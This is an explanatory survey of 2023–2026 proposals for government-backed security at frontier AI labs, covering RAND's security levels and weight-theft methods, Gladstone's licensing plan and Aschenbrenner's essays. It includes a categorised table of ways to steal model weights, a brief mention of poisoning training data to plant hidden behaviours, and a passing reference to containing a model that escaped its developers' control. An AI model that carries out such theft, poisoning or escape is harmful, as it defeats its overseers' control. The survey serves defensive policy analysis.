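# Proposals for Government-Backed Security at Frontier AI Labs, 2023 to 2026: Who Proposed What, and What Governments Adopted

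## What would be protected, from whom, and what government could do

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American examples. Since 2023 think tanks, investors, essayists, legislators and the labs themselves have argued, mainly in the United States, over how government should help protect these companies from foreign states that might steal from them or sabotage their work. State-backed lab security is any such protection that government requires, pays for, staffs or assists. The US government has long required nuclear power plant operators to meet federal security rules and defence contractors to guard classified information in prescribed ways. Frontier labs developed as ordinary technology companies, and much of the dispute is over which of these precedents, if any, fits them.

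### What a frontier lab holds

The most obvious target is the file containing a model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and store what the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, focused on them because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model, from computing power to research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy requires much less. Besides the weights, a thief needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

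Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse or close accounts because the model runs on its own servers. It has no such control over a copy on someone else's machines. The holder can easily duplicate the file, and deleting the original does not remove the duplicates. RAND pointed to press accounts of leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral, and judged that at least one of the two had put a leading model permanently beyond its developer's control. RAND left out open-weight models because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so guarding one copy would serve no purpose.

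Frontier weights are easier to defend because of their size. They fill terabytes, so a lab can keep them on a few machines and limit how fast data leaves those machines. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, lack this advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, includes among these secrets new network designs, ways of cleaning data, techniques for improving a model after its main training, and methods for running it more cheaply. Improvements of this sort halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Many are short enough to say aloud, and experts at a workshop held for the paper thought that even the attention mechanism, the idea at the core of modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard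 phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival who had obtained this method before publication would have kept the advantage in each later generation of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts ranked human intelligence, meaning bribing employees, planting them or simply getting them to talk, as the most serious threat to such knowledge. Protecting it therefore involves security measures around hiring, travel and conversation, where a company has fewer tools than a government and staff have more to lose from restrictions.

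A foreign state might also prefer to slow a lab down through sabotage. The obvious targets are training clusters, the data centres full of specialised chips on which labs train their models, but some kinds of tampering are harder to notice. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) list the data that goes into a model as an asset to protect, since an attacker could poison it or use it to plant a hidden behaviour. They wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security engineers from frontier labs. Their draft would isolate all outside data until software and human reviewers had screened it, although they concede that detecting such attacks reliably is still an open research problem.

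### Five levels of security

The protection a lab needs depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study, drawing on interviews with security experts, set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and matched each to a class of attacker defined by people, time and money. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also meets every requirement of SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | One measure it requires |
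|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
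| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Except in live use, weights stay on a network with no outside connection |

The step from SL4 to SL5 is larger than the numbering suggests. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, whereas the SL5 class covers only the handful they care about most. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 systems, saying they "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of their attackers, whereas a system at a lower level "can likely thwart" its attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but split over the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against any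 attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. A proposal that labs should "reach SL5" therefore sets a goal that no particular list of measures has been shown to achieve.

Proposals also differ in what the security levels cover. The original scale covers the theft of weights but not sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, and they think a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. Thiergart and colleagues extended SL5 itself to cover tampering and disruption.

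RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, the highest security level on its scale, was not yet possible and that fully achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. By 2026, Thiergart and colleagues had designed a five-tier vetting scheme for lab employees, which they describe as the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearances. They still listed as an open question whether private vetting could be good enough.

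### The agencies and the range of roles

Six American bodies recur in the proposals. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates much of federal AI policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards that most companies adopt by choice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST and called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, evaluates frontier models by agreement with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, collects foreign signals intelligence, helps protect classified networks, and runs an AI Security Center that works with industry. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and assists operators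 of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, administers export controls.

These bodies' involvement in a lab's security could range from barely noticeable to total. At the light end, government publishes guidance that a company may ignore, such as NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft to extend. Government can also share intelligence, warning a lab which foreign groups are targeting it and how they work. Granting security clearances is more intrusive because officials investigate individual employees, but cleared staff can then receive warnings too secret to send to anyone else. Testing a lab's defences is more intrusive still, because the company has to let the state see its weaknesses. This is usually done by red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks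 the company as a foreign service would.

All of this can be voluntary. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The memorandum suggests sharing threat intelligence, running joint red-team exercises, helping to vet personnel, and strengthening physical and digital security at data centres. It also provides for joint research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", which introduces another role for government, paying for security. Public money usually binds a company more than advice does, because it tends to come with conditions.

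Procurement conditions bind a lab more tightly still, because it must meet the government's security terms to win a contract, though it can decline the business. A legal mandate removes that choice by requiring every developer it covers to meet the standard, submit to inspection and pay penalties for failure. Finally, government could run the work itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) came close to this by proposing a US-led partnership of allied governments and private companies, one of its four proposed institutions for governing and developing frontier AI.

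The order is approximate, because a mandate to report break-ins might burden a lab less than a voluntary programme that puts half the lab's researchers through background checks.

Export control fits poorly in this range of options because it governs who may use a model, not how the lab secures it. It can still be the most forceful tool available. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for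 Mythos 5.

### Three positions

Most contributors to the debate fall into one of three camps. Supporters of a mandate want a legal duty on developers to meet security standards, backed by inspection and penalties. Supporters of partnership want government to offer help that companies can accept or decline, from guidance and intelligence to money. Supporters of laissez-faire want companies to choose their own security and government to punish harmful acts, such as breaking into a computer, without regulating how anyone develops AI. Procurement conditions fall between partnership and mandate because they are legally voluntary but may be nearly compulsory for a lab that depends on federal contracts. Government-run development would involve government more than any of the three camps propose. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) divides a similar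 range of government involvement into four options.

These labels describe measures better than they describe organisations. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the NSA offer frontier developers threat detection on a voluntary basis, which is partnership. It also proposes that federal agencies speed up technical standards for high-security data centres, and that Congress give CAISI a statutory basis and at least $84 million a year. Its final proposal, that government accredit outside auditors of frontier developers, could go beyond partnership, because regulators or procurement officers could later make accreditation compulsory.

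The Trump administration was no more uniform. The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme for government to examine powerful models before release. He added that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Ten days later, the order to Anthropic compelled the company to seek a licence, on different legal grounds and for a different purpose.

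### How to read a submission to government

Much of the evidence about who wants what comes from replies to requests for information (RFIs), notices in which US agencies invite public comment before making policy. The most important RFI for lab security was the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on behalf of OSTP on 6 February, while the government was preparing the plan. Anyone could reply until 15 March, with one reply of up to 15 pages allowed per person or institution. Replies could address any AI policy topic, and the notice suggested about twenty, from energy use to export controls. They were voluntary and created no contract or other obligation for either side.

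Each reply had to include a statement that its author had approved it for public release and that it contained no confidential business information. The government then put the replies online. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page of the federal office that coordinates computing research, hosts 10,068 of them.

These rules make a submission good evidence of what an organisation was willing to ask of a particular administration under its own name on a known date, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders believed in private. The notice stated that the plan should prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, and it criticised the previous president's AI order for imposing them. A lab that privately favoured a mandate therefore had an obvious reason to ask for something milder. The ban on confidential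 material also kept labs from describing their own security weaknesses, which would have been the most persuasive argument for help. Omissions are even harder to interpret. With 15 pages for all of AI policy, an organisation might have left out lab security because it opposed government involvement or because it had used up its space on chips and copyright.

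## Recommendations on model weights and government's role, 2023 to mid-2024

### From promises to a reporting duty

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies signed voluntary commitments published by the White House. The American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third of the eight commitments concerns model weights. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies each promise to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

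This promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. The White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier, so the best systems in use that July were not covered. For insider security, companies promised the same protection they already gave their most valuable trade secrets, and the commitments included no inspection. The commitments also did not bar companies from giving weights away. Meta signed them and, in the same month, published the weights of its Llama 2 model for anyone to download.

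The White House asked little of government in return. The companies agreed to share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but that commitment did not mention attempted thefts. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations.

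The text refers to "cyber and insider threats" and names no country. However, according to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the head of the NSA, Paul Nakasone, and the US cyberspace ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, had both warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already given leading labs cybersecurity briefings, so some partnership existed before there was a written policy for it.

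Four days after signing the commitments, Anthropic went further in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), which argued that labs should protect advanced models, and the research behind them, far better than other commercial technology. Its main request to labs was two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and thought that even small labs could manage it. It also urged labs to adopt two existing standards for secure software development, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and a supply-chain standard called SLSA, which together would make it possible to trace any deployed model back to the company that built it.

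Anthropic proposed that the government begin by setting security requirements in its contracts with AI companies and the cloud providers that host them, as it had done with software firms. A 2021 executive order had led to new security guidelines for federal software contracts, and software firms invested heavily in meeting NIST's framework to keep their federal business. Because many labs run their models on the servers of US cloud firms, contract terms for those firms would work much like regulation of the whole market and could take effect sooner. Anthropic said mandates might become appropriate "in time".

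The post is best known for comparing frontier AI with critical infrastructure. Anthropic wanted government and labs to cooperate as government and banks already do. It suggested making frontier AI a special sub-sector of the existing information technology sector, which would let labs and agencies exchange information about "highly resourced malicious cyber actors".

The remedy does not quite match that danger. RAND later sorted security measures by the attacker they are meant to stop. It placed compliance with NIST's software framework at SL2, the level for opportunistic hackers, and multi-party authorisation at SL3, the level for criminal syndicates and insiders. Anthropic did say that labs would have to go beyond these measures as models improved. It was already putting them in place, so a rule requiring them would have cost it less than it would have cost a rival that had not started.

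Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, estimated in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half of his working time protecting the file that held the company's model weights. He said Anthropic worried less about losing intellectual property than about a powerful technology spreading to people who would misuse it. He also complained of a shortage of qualified security engineers.

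President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, added the first legal duty for developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious security risks. The order, as quoted by VentureBeat, required companies to tell the federal government who owned and held the weights of such models, and to describe "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". The clause set no minimum standard, so a lab with poor defences could comply by describing them accurately. The government stood to gain information it would have needed before deciding whether to demand anything stronger, but the duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

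### How RAND studied theft

Neither the commitments nor the order specified what adequate protection would consist of. RAND researchers tried to do so in an interim report in 2023 and a final report in May 2024. In the interim report, they identified about 40 distinct ways to steal weights and stressed that attackers were already using them against other targets. Its lead author, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat that the danger lay in future models. Nevo thought it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon, and that labs were not on track to protect them against the attackers they would then face.

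RAND interviewed 32 experts for the final report. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also used academic papers, government documents and reports of past attacks. They listed an attack method if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully. Without such evidence, they listed it if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to real cases that were not public. The list includes some of the most advanced state methods on the basis of this testimony, which readers cannot check.

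The final list has 38 methods in nine categories. RAND estimated how feasible each method was, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for each of the five classes of attacker that correspond to SL1 to SL5. Experts gave scores, commented on the draft results, and later debated them in workshops. The published scores show roughly the middle of expert opinion, because some experts gave ranges or only comments, and most assessed fewer than half of the methods. The researchers excluded opinions contradicted by recorded attacks. The table shows one method from each category, with RAND's scores for four of the five classes.

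| Category (number of methods) | One method in it | Amateurs | Syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Exploiting a code flaw in the access system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
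| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Training an imitation on the model's outputs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual routes to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with outside code the lab uses | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
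| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each score covers a single operation, and any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as success, even if much remains to be done. A 5 therefore does not mean that a state would probably get the weights. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 protection, plus any particular defence the method is meant to defeat, such as tamper-resistant hardware. A well-defended lab should therefore do better against any one attempt than the table implies, but a state can make many attempts.

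RAND largely used the ratings to assign defences to security levels, placing each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the corresponding attack. An armed break-in scores 1 for criminal syndicates and 2 for standard state operations, so by this rule a lab first has to defend against one at SL4. The researchers adjusted these placements in further rounds with the experts, partly because defences interact and partly because a secure system needs spare layers in case some fail.

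The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and differed widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible AI-specific attacks were. RAND suspected that its assessments were, if anything, too low. National security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, so estimates based on detected attacks will miss many of the worst. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so another theft costs them less than the price of developing the tools would suggest.

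### What RAND asked of labs and what it left open

RAND (2024) gave labs eight urgent priorities. It judged most of them achievable within about a year and found that labs had not yet fully carried them out. It recommended that labs start with a security plan aimed specifically at weight theft, then move all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems and let fewer people access them. The software staff use to work with the weights should make copying hard. RAND also called for insider threat programmes, several layers of defence, and tests by outside teams that can imitate realistic attackers.

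The eighth priority, confidential computing, protects data inside special hardware even while a computer is processing it, so someone who breaks into the rest of the machine still cannot read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly favoured it, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about cutting the number of people with access to model weights. Some thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. To address both concerns, RAND proposed a better interface that would let researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold weights. Some considered this very effective and barely disruptive, while others thought it useless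 and harmful to legitimate work. Companies that argue strict security hurts productivity could therefore cite some of RAND's own interviewees.

In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It gave five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and install the necessary measures. It wanted labs to start early on three of them: physical limits on the bandwidth of outside connections, completely isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that would answer users' queries without exposing the weights. RAND doubted that anyone would do this work "without proactive solicitation", but did not say who should solicit it.

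RAND was just as brief about the help that SL5 would probably need from the national security community, and did not specify what form it would take. The SL5 measures give some indication. They include protection equivalent to what the US government requires for the most restricted Top Secret information, an active search for unknown software flaws, hardware and software from extremely reliable suppliers or the lab itself, and personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material. A company could buy some of this, but it would have much more difficulty getting knowledge of secret foreign methods or access to the background investigations behind a government clearance. These seem the likeliest places for the state to help. RAND did not choose between voluntary help and a mandate, or say who should pay.

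RAND deliberately addressed its measures to labs and left government action outside the study's scope. It called its security levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and did not say which level any given model should meet. It offered the levels as a common vocabulary that officials could use to question a company's plans, "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments". It also offered them as a rough blueprint for the safety policies that labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish. Those policies called for stronger safeguards for more capable models but lacked concrete security plans.

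The study nonetheless contains evidence that government help has limited value. US intelligence assessments held that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure. RAND concluded that the requirements and resources given to critical infrastructure sectors such as banking did not reliably produce security against foreign states, which weakens the case that treating labs like banks would be enough. Its examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security also included several US intelligence agencies.

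Some of the technical obstacles have since shrunk. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an isolated facility for running models, with one-way data links and mathematically verified components, and says it could be built today from proven technology. Because the facility allows only limited connections and fixed software, the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It could not support an ordinary commercial service open to the internet, the case RAND called infeasible in 2024. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of how its main workflows and infrastructure would look under "extreme security practices", which falls short of running the company that way. Nevo later argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone would not secure the labs, a question the 2024 study had left unanswered.

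### Gladstone AI's plan for licences

The strongest proposal for a mandate in these months came from *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI in November 2022. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm that briefed officials on AI, and TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) puts the price of the report at $250,000. *Defense in Depth* drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people in governments, cloud companies, safety organisations and frontier labs. Its first page states that its views do not reflect those of the State Department, which headlines about a government-commissioned report tended to obscure.

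Harris and colleagues cited two dangers: weaponisation, which includes the risk of theft, and loss of control. They argued that competition pushes labs to spend on capability at the expense of security, and that poor security could let someone steal the most advanced systems from their American developers and use them against the United States. They compared the risks to those of weapons of mass destruction and thought them serious enough to justify unprecedented measures.

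The plan has two main stages. For the first one to three years, the executive branch would impose interim safeguards on advanced AI developers, set up a task force to oversee them, create an observatory to track AI developments, and tighten controls on the supply of advanced chips and other inputs. Congress would then establish a permanent regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to write rules and issue licences. New laws would define civil and criminal liability and give government emergency powers to respond to fast-moving incidents. Government would also fund research on AI safety and security, prepare for emergencies, and seek an international agency to verify that countries kept to the same rules.

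*On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a review by a writer on AI, describes the fuller version of the plan, which sets tiers based on the computation used in training. Developers in the upper tiers would need approval before training a model, and above a further threshold they could not train it at all. Developers would also have a legal duty of care that included safeguarding weights and preventing unauthorised use. Controls on publishing some research into AI capabilities would extend the regime from weights towards algorithmic secrets. Order 14110 had required labs to describe their security, but under this plan a lab with inadequate security could be held liable in court or lose its licence.

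One objection was that such rules would hand the lead to other countries. The plan accepted that they would slow companies down, as would any rule that stops companies from competing by ignoring catastrophic risks. On security, though, Harris and colleagues thought the rules would protect the American lead, because a rival that can steal American weights gains from every American advance. Mowshowitz agreed. This is probably the plan's best argument on lab security, since it works even for someone who cares only about national advantage. But it assumes that the required measures would stop foreign states, which RAND's experts doubted at the highest level.

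Mowshowitz already believed most of the plan's claims, which gives the criticism of its evidence more weight. The plan quoted alarming remarks from inside the labs, but Mowshowitz found only three such accounts in its discussion of whether labs could keep control of their systems, although some two hundred people had been consulted. A sceptic could fairly assume that these were the three most worried people. Mowshowitz wanted statistics, such as the share of lab staff who thought their employer was unprepared, and judged that the plan would not persuade an informed sceptic. Mowshowitz also found it strange that no stolen frontier model had publicly turned up, and guessed that nobody had yet seriously tried to steal one. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that there was "a lot of hype" in the report but also "a lot of real-world threats".

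The thresholds drew sharper objections. According to Mowshowitz, the plan would ban training starting at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about half of what GPT-4 had used by one estimate. Executive Order 14110 had required developers to report to the government only at 10²⁶, ten times the plan's apparent threshold for a ban. Mowshowitz supported the tiers themselves, but he thought a ban below 10²⁷ was unrealistic and wanted the duty to protect weights to start somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

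A commenter from Gladstone's side replied under the review that all the figures were examples of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that the plan included several notices to that effect. The commenter said Gladstone had avoided firm numbers because the field was moving so fast that any threshold might soon be out of date. The commenter did not address the complaint about anecdotal evidence. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but observed that readers will treat a specific number as a proposal despite any disclaimers.

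The federal government was unlikely to adopt the plan. TIME broke the story on 11 March 2024 in *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs. Existing policy set computing thresholds that triggered reporting and other requirements, and Allen expected that approach to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock". California legislators considered a narrower mandate that year in a bill, SB 1047. The federal government has never created the proposed licensing agency, although the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the Trump administration's actions in 2026 amounted to licensing in practice.

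### Open weights and the value of guarding closed ones

All these documents assume that it matters who holds a model's weights, but supporters of open models disputed how much. In late 2023, researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued in a policy brief, quoted by VentureBeat, that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond closed models and older technologies. They found the evidence for such a risk "quite limited" and thought open models useful for competition, innovation and transparency. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, said it was already "too late" to worry about leaks because people everywhere knew how to train models. Clinton, on the other side, agreed that the open models of the day were not the main worry, and concluded that governments should regulate frontier models first.

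The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, addressed the dispute in a 2024 report. It considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring open models while preparing to respond, or actively promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised against restricting publication "at this time". It recommended that government instead collect evidence on particular risks, evaluate it and act on the results, while keeping the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. NTIA asked nothing new of developers and left most of the work to government, which would need the staff and expertise to notice a dangerous development and react quickly.

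NTIA's recommendation concerned weights that developers chose to publish. Closed weights still needed protection, because a company's freedom to publish its model does not entitle a foreign intelligence service to steal it. But the recommendation does affect how much protection is worth paying for. If anyone can download a model of similar ability, a thief gains little from stealing the closed one, so the case for expensive security depends on the closed model being well ahead of the best open alternatives. RAND had taken a similar view, listing the availability of comparable capabilities among the factors to weigh when choosing a security level.

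Monitoring also depends on closed weights staying secure. NTIA wanted the government to wait for evidence before restricting anything. That is reasonable while the most capable models remain with their developers and officials have time to examine what those models can do, but restricting a model's weights comes too late once a thief has copied them.

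## "Situational Awareness" and the argument for securing labs like a defence project

In June 2024, shortly after RAND's final report appeared, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on where he expected AI to stand by 2030. The essays recast lab security as a question of military survival. Gladstone AI had asked for a regulator that could issue licences. Aschenbrenner thought such plans missed the point, because he did not believe any US government would leave such a powerful technology to start-ups for long.

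Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and the company dismissed him in spring 2024. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that he has said the discussions over his exit covered a security memo he had sent to the board and his views on nationalising the technology. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the specifics.

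### The argument, premise by premise

Aschenbrenner uses two terms throughout. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do the work of an expert such as an AI researcher. Superintelligence is AI much smarter than any human. His argument about the labs has six steps:

1. AI that can automate AI research is only a few years away.
2. Whoever reaches superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage.
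3. China's intelligence services will try to steal the technology, eventually with everything they have.
4. Algorithmic secrets need protection now, and model weights will need it soon.
5. Private companies cannot stop such a service on their own.
6. Government must therefore help secure the labs, and it will end up directing their most advanced work.

According to Dubach, Aschenbrenner extrapolated his timeline by assuming that the computing power used in training would keep growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms would contribute as much again. He expected further gains from removing limits on models' existing abilities, for instance by letting them reason step by step. Together, these gains would increase effective computing power roughly a hundred-thousandfold over GPT-4 by 2027, which he thought was enough for another leap like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Axios' *Leopold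 Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as calling it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Such models could then build better successors, a feedback loop he called an intelligence explosion.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the series, Aschenbrenner supported the military premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the US-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. He reasoned that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. This is the most speculative of the six steps. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum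 and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

In the chapter "Lock Down the Labs" of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner illustrated the risk of espionage with the case of a Google employee whom US prosecutors had charged with stealing AI code. According to the indictment, the employee pasted the code into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which was enough to escape immediate detection. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese government to make a much greater effort once it understood what AGI would mean, with billions of dollars, thousands of staff and possibly special forces.

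RAND had concentrated on weights in 2024, but Aschenbrenner put algorithmic secrets first. He thought a stolen copy of GPT-4 would do little for China, whereas the labs were already developing the methods that would lead to AGI. He estimated that these methods could soon be worth a tenfold to hundredfold increase in computing power. US export controls, by comparison, had made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. He rejected the objection that stolen methods are useless without practical know-how, arguing that Chinese labs already knew how to run large training jobs and that the missing ideas could be explained in an hour's call. He expected weights to become the greater worry once a model could do AI research, because a thief could use the copy to start an intelligence explosion immediately. The hardware and data centres needed to protect weights take years to develop,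 so he wanted that work to start at once too.

The evidence that companies cannot manage alone is weaker. Aschenbrenner cited Russian hackers' theft of Microsoft executives' emails and the estimate of one unnamed security expert. The expert thought that even after a crash programme by private firms, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project would bring the chance below ten per cent. RAND had also expected SL5 to need government help, but that is much less than a government project. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful state espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He acknowledged that the government's record was imperfect but argued that nobody else had the powers or the expertise.

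### What each security measure assumes

Aschenbrenner's measures for keeping out a determined state go far beyond the two-party control that Anthropic proposed in 2023. These measures do not all depend on the same premises.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | What a reader must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres with no outside connection, guarded like a secure military base | Weights | AI that automates research is near (1), and its weights will soon attract a state's greatest effort (3 and 4) |
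| Vetting, monitoring and strict limits on who knows what | Algorithmic secrets | The secrets are valuable now and spies want them (3 and 4) |
| Research only in SCIFs, rooms built for handling classified information | Algorithmic secrets | The same, and the secrets matter as much as military ones (2) |
| Government-run security, including clearances, prison for leaks and attack tests by the NSA | Both | Companies cannot stop a determined state alone (5) |

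The case for basic vetting requires the fewest assumptions. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. A company worried about ordinary commercial espionage has reason to limit access to those who need it, whatever it believes about superintelligence. Trading firms show that this is possible, since they keep their secrets even though their staff could ruin them in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

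The case for isolated data centres depends more on the timeline being right, because a lab has to pay for them years before it has a model that warrants them. There is also a reason to build them that is unrelated to China: a lab could use one to contain a model that had escaped its developers' control. Aschenbrenner wanted the same isolation for the data centres that run finished models, which he expected to hold far more chips than the training clusters and feared would be less well protected. But a lab that followed this advice could not sell its best models over the internet in the ordinary way.

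### Security now, a government project later

Aschenbrenner wanted security to tighten in stages. Labs would first adopt the kind of security used by secretive hedge funds or by Google for its customers' data, which he thought was well within their abilities. Over the next couple of years, they would work with government to adopt the harsher measures. He reasoned that China had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, so security only had to stay ahead of the effort China was actually making.

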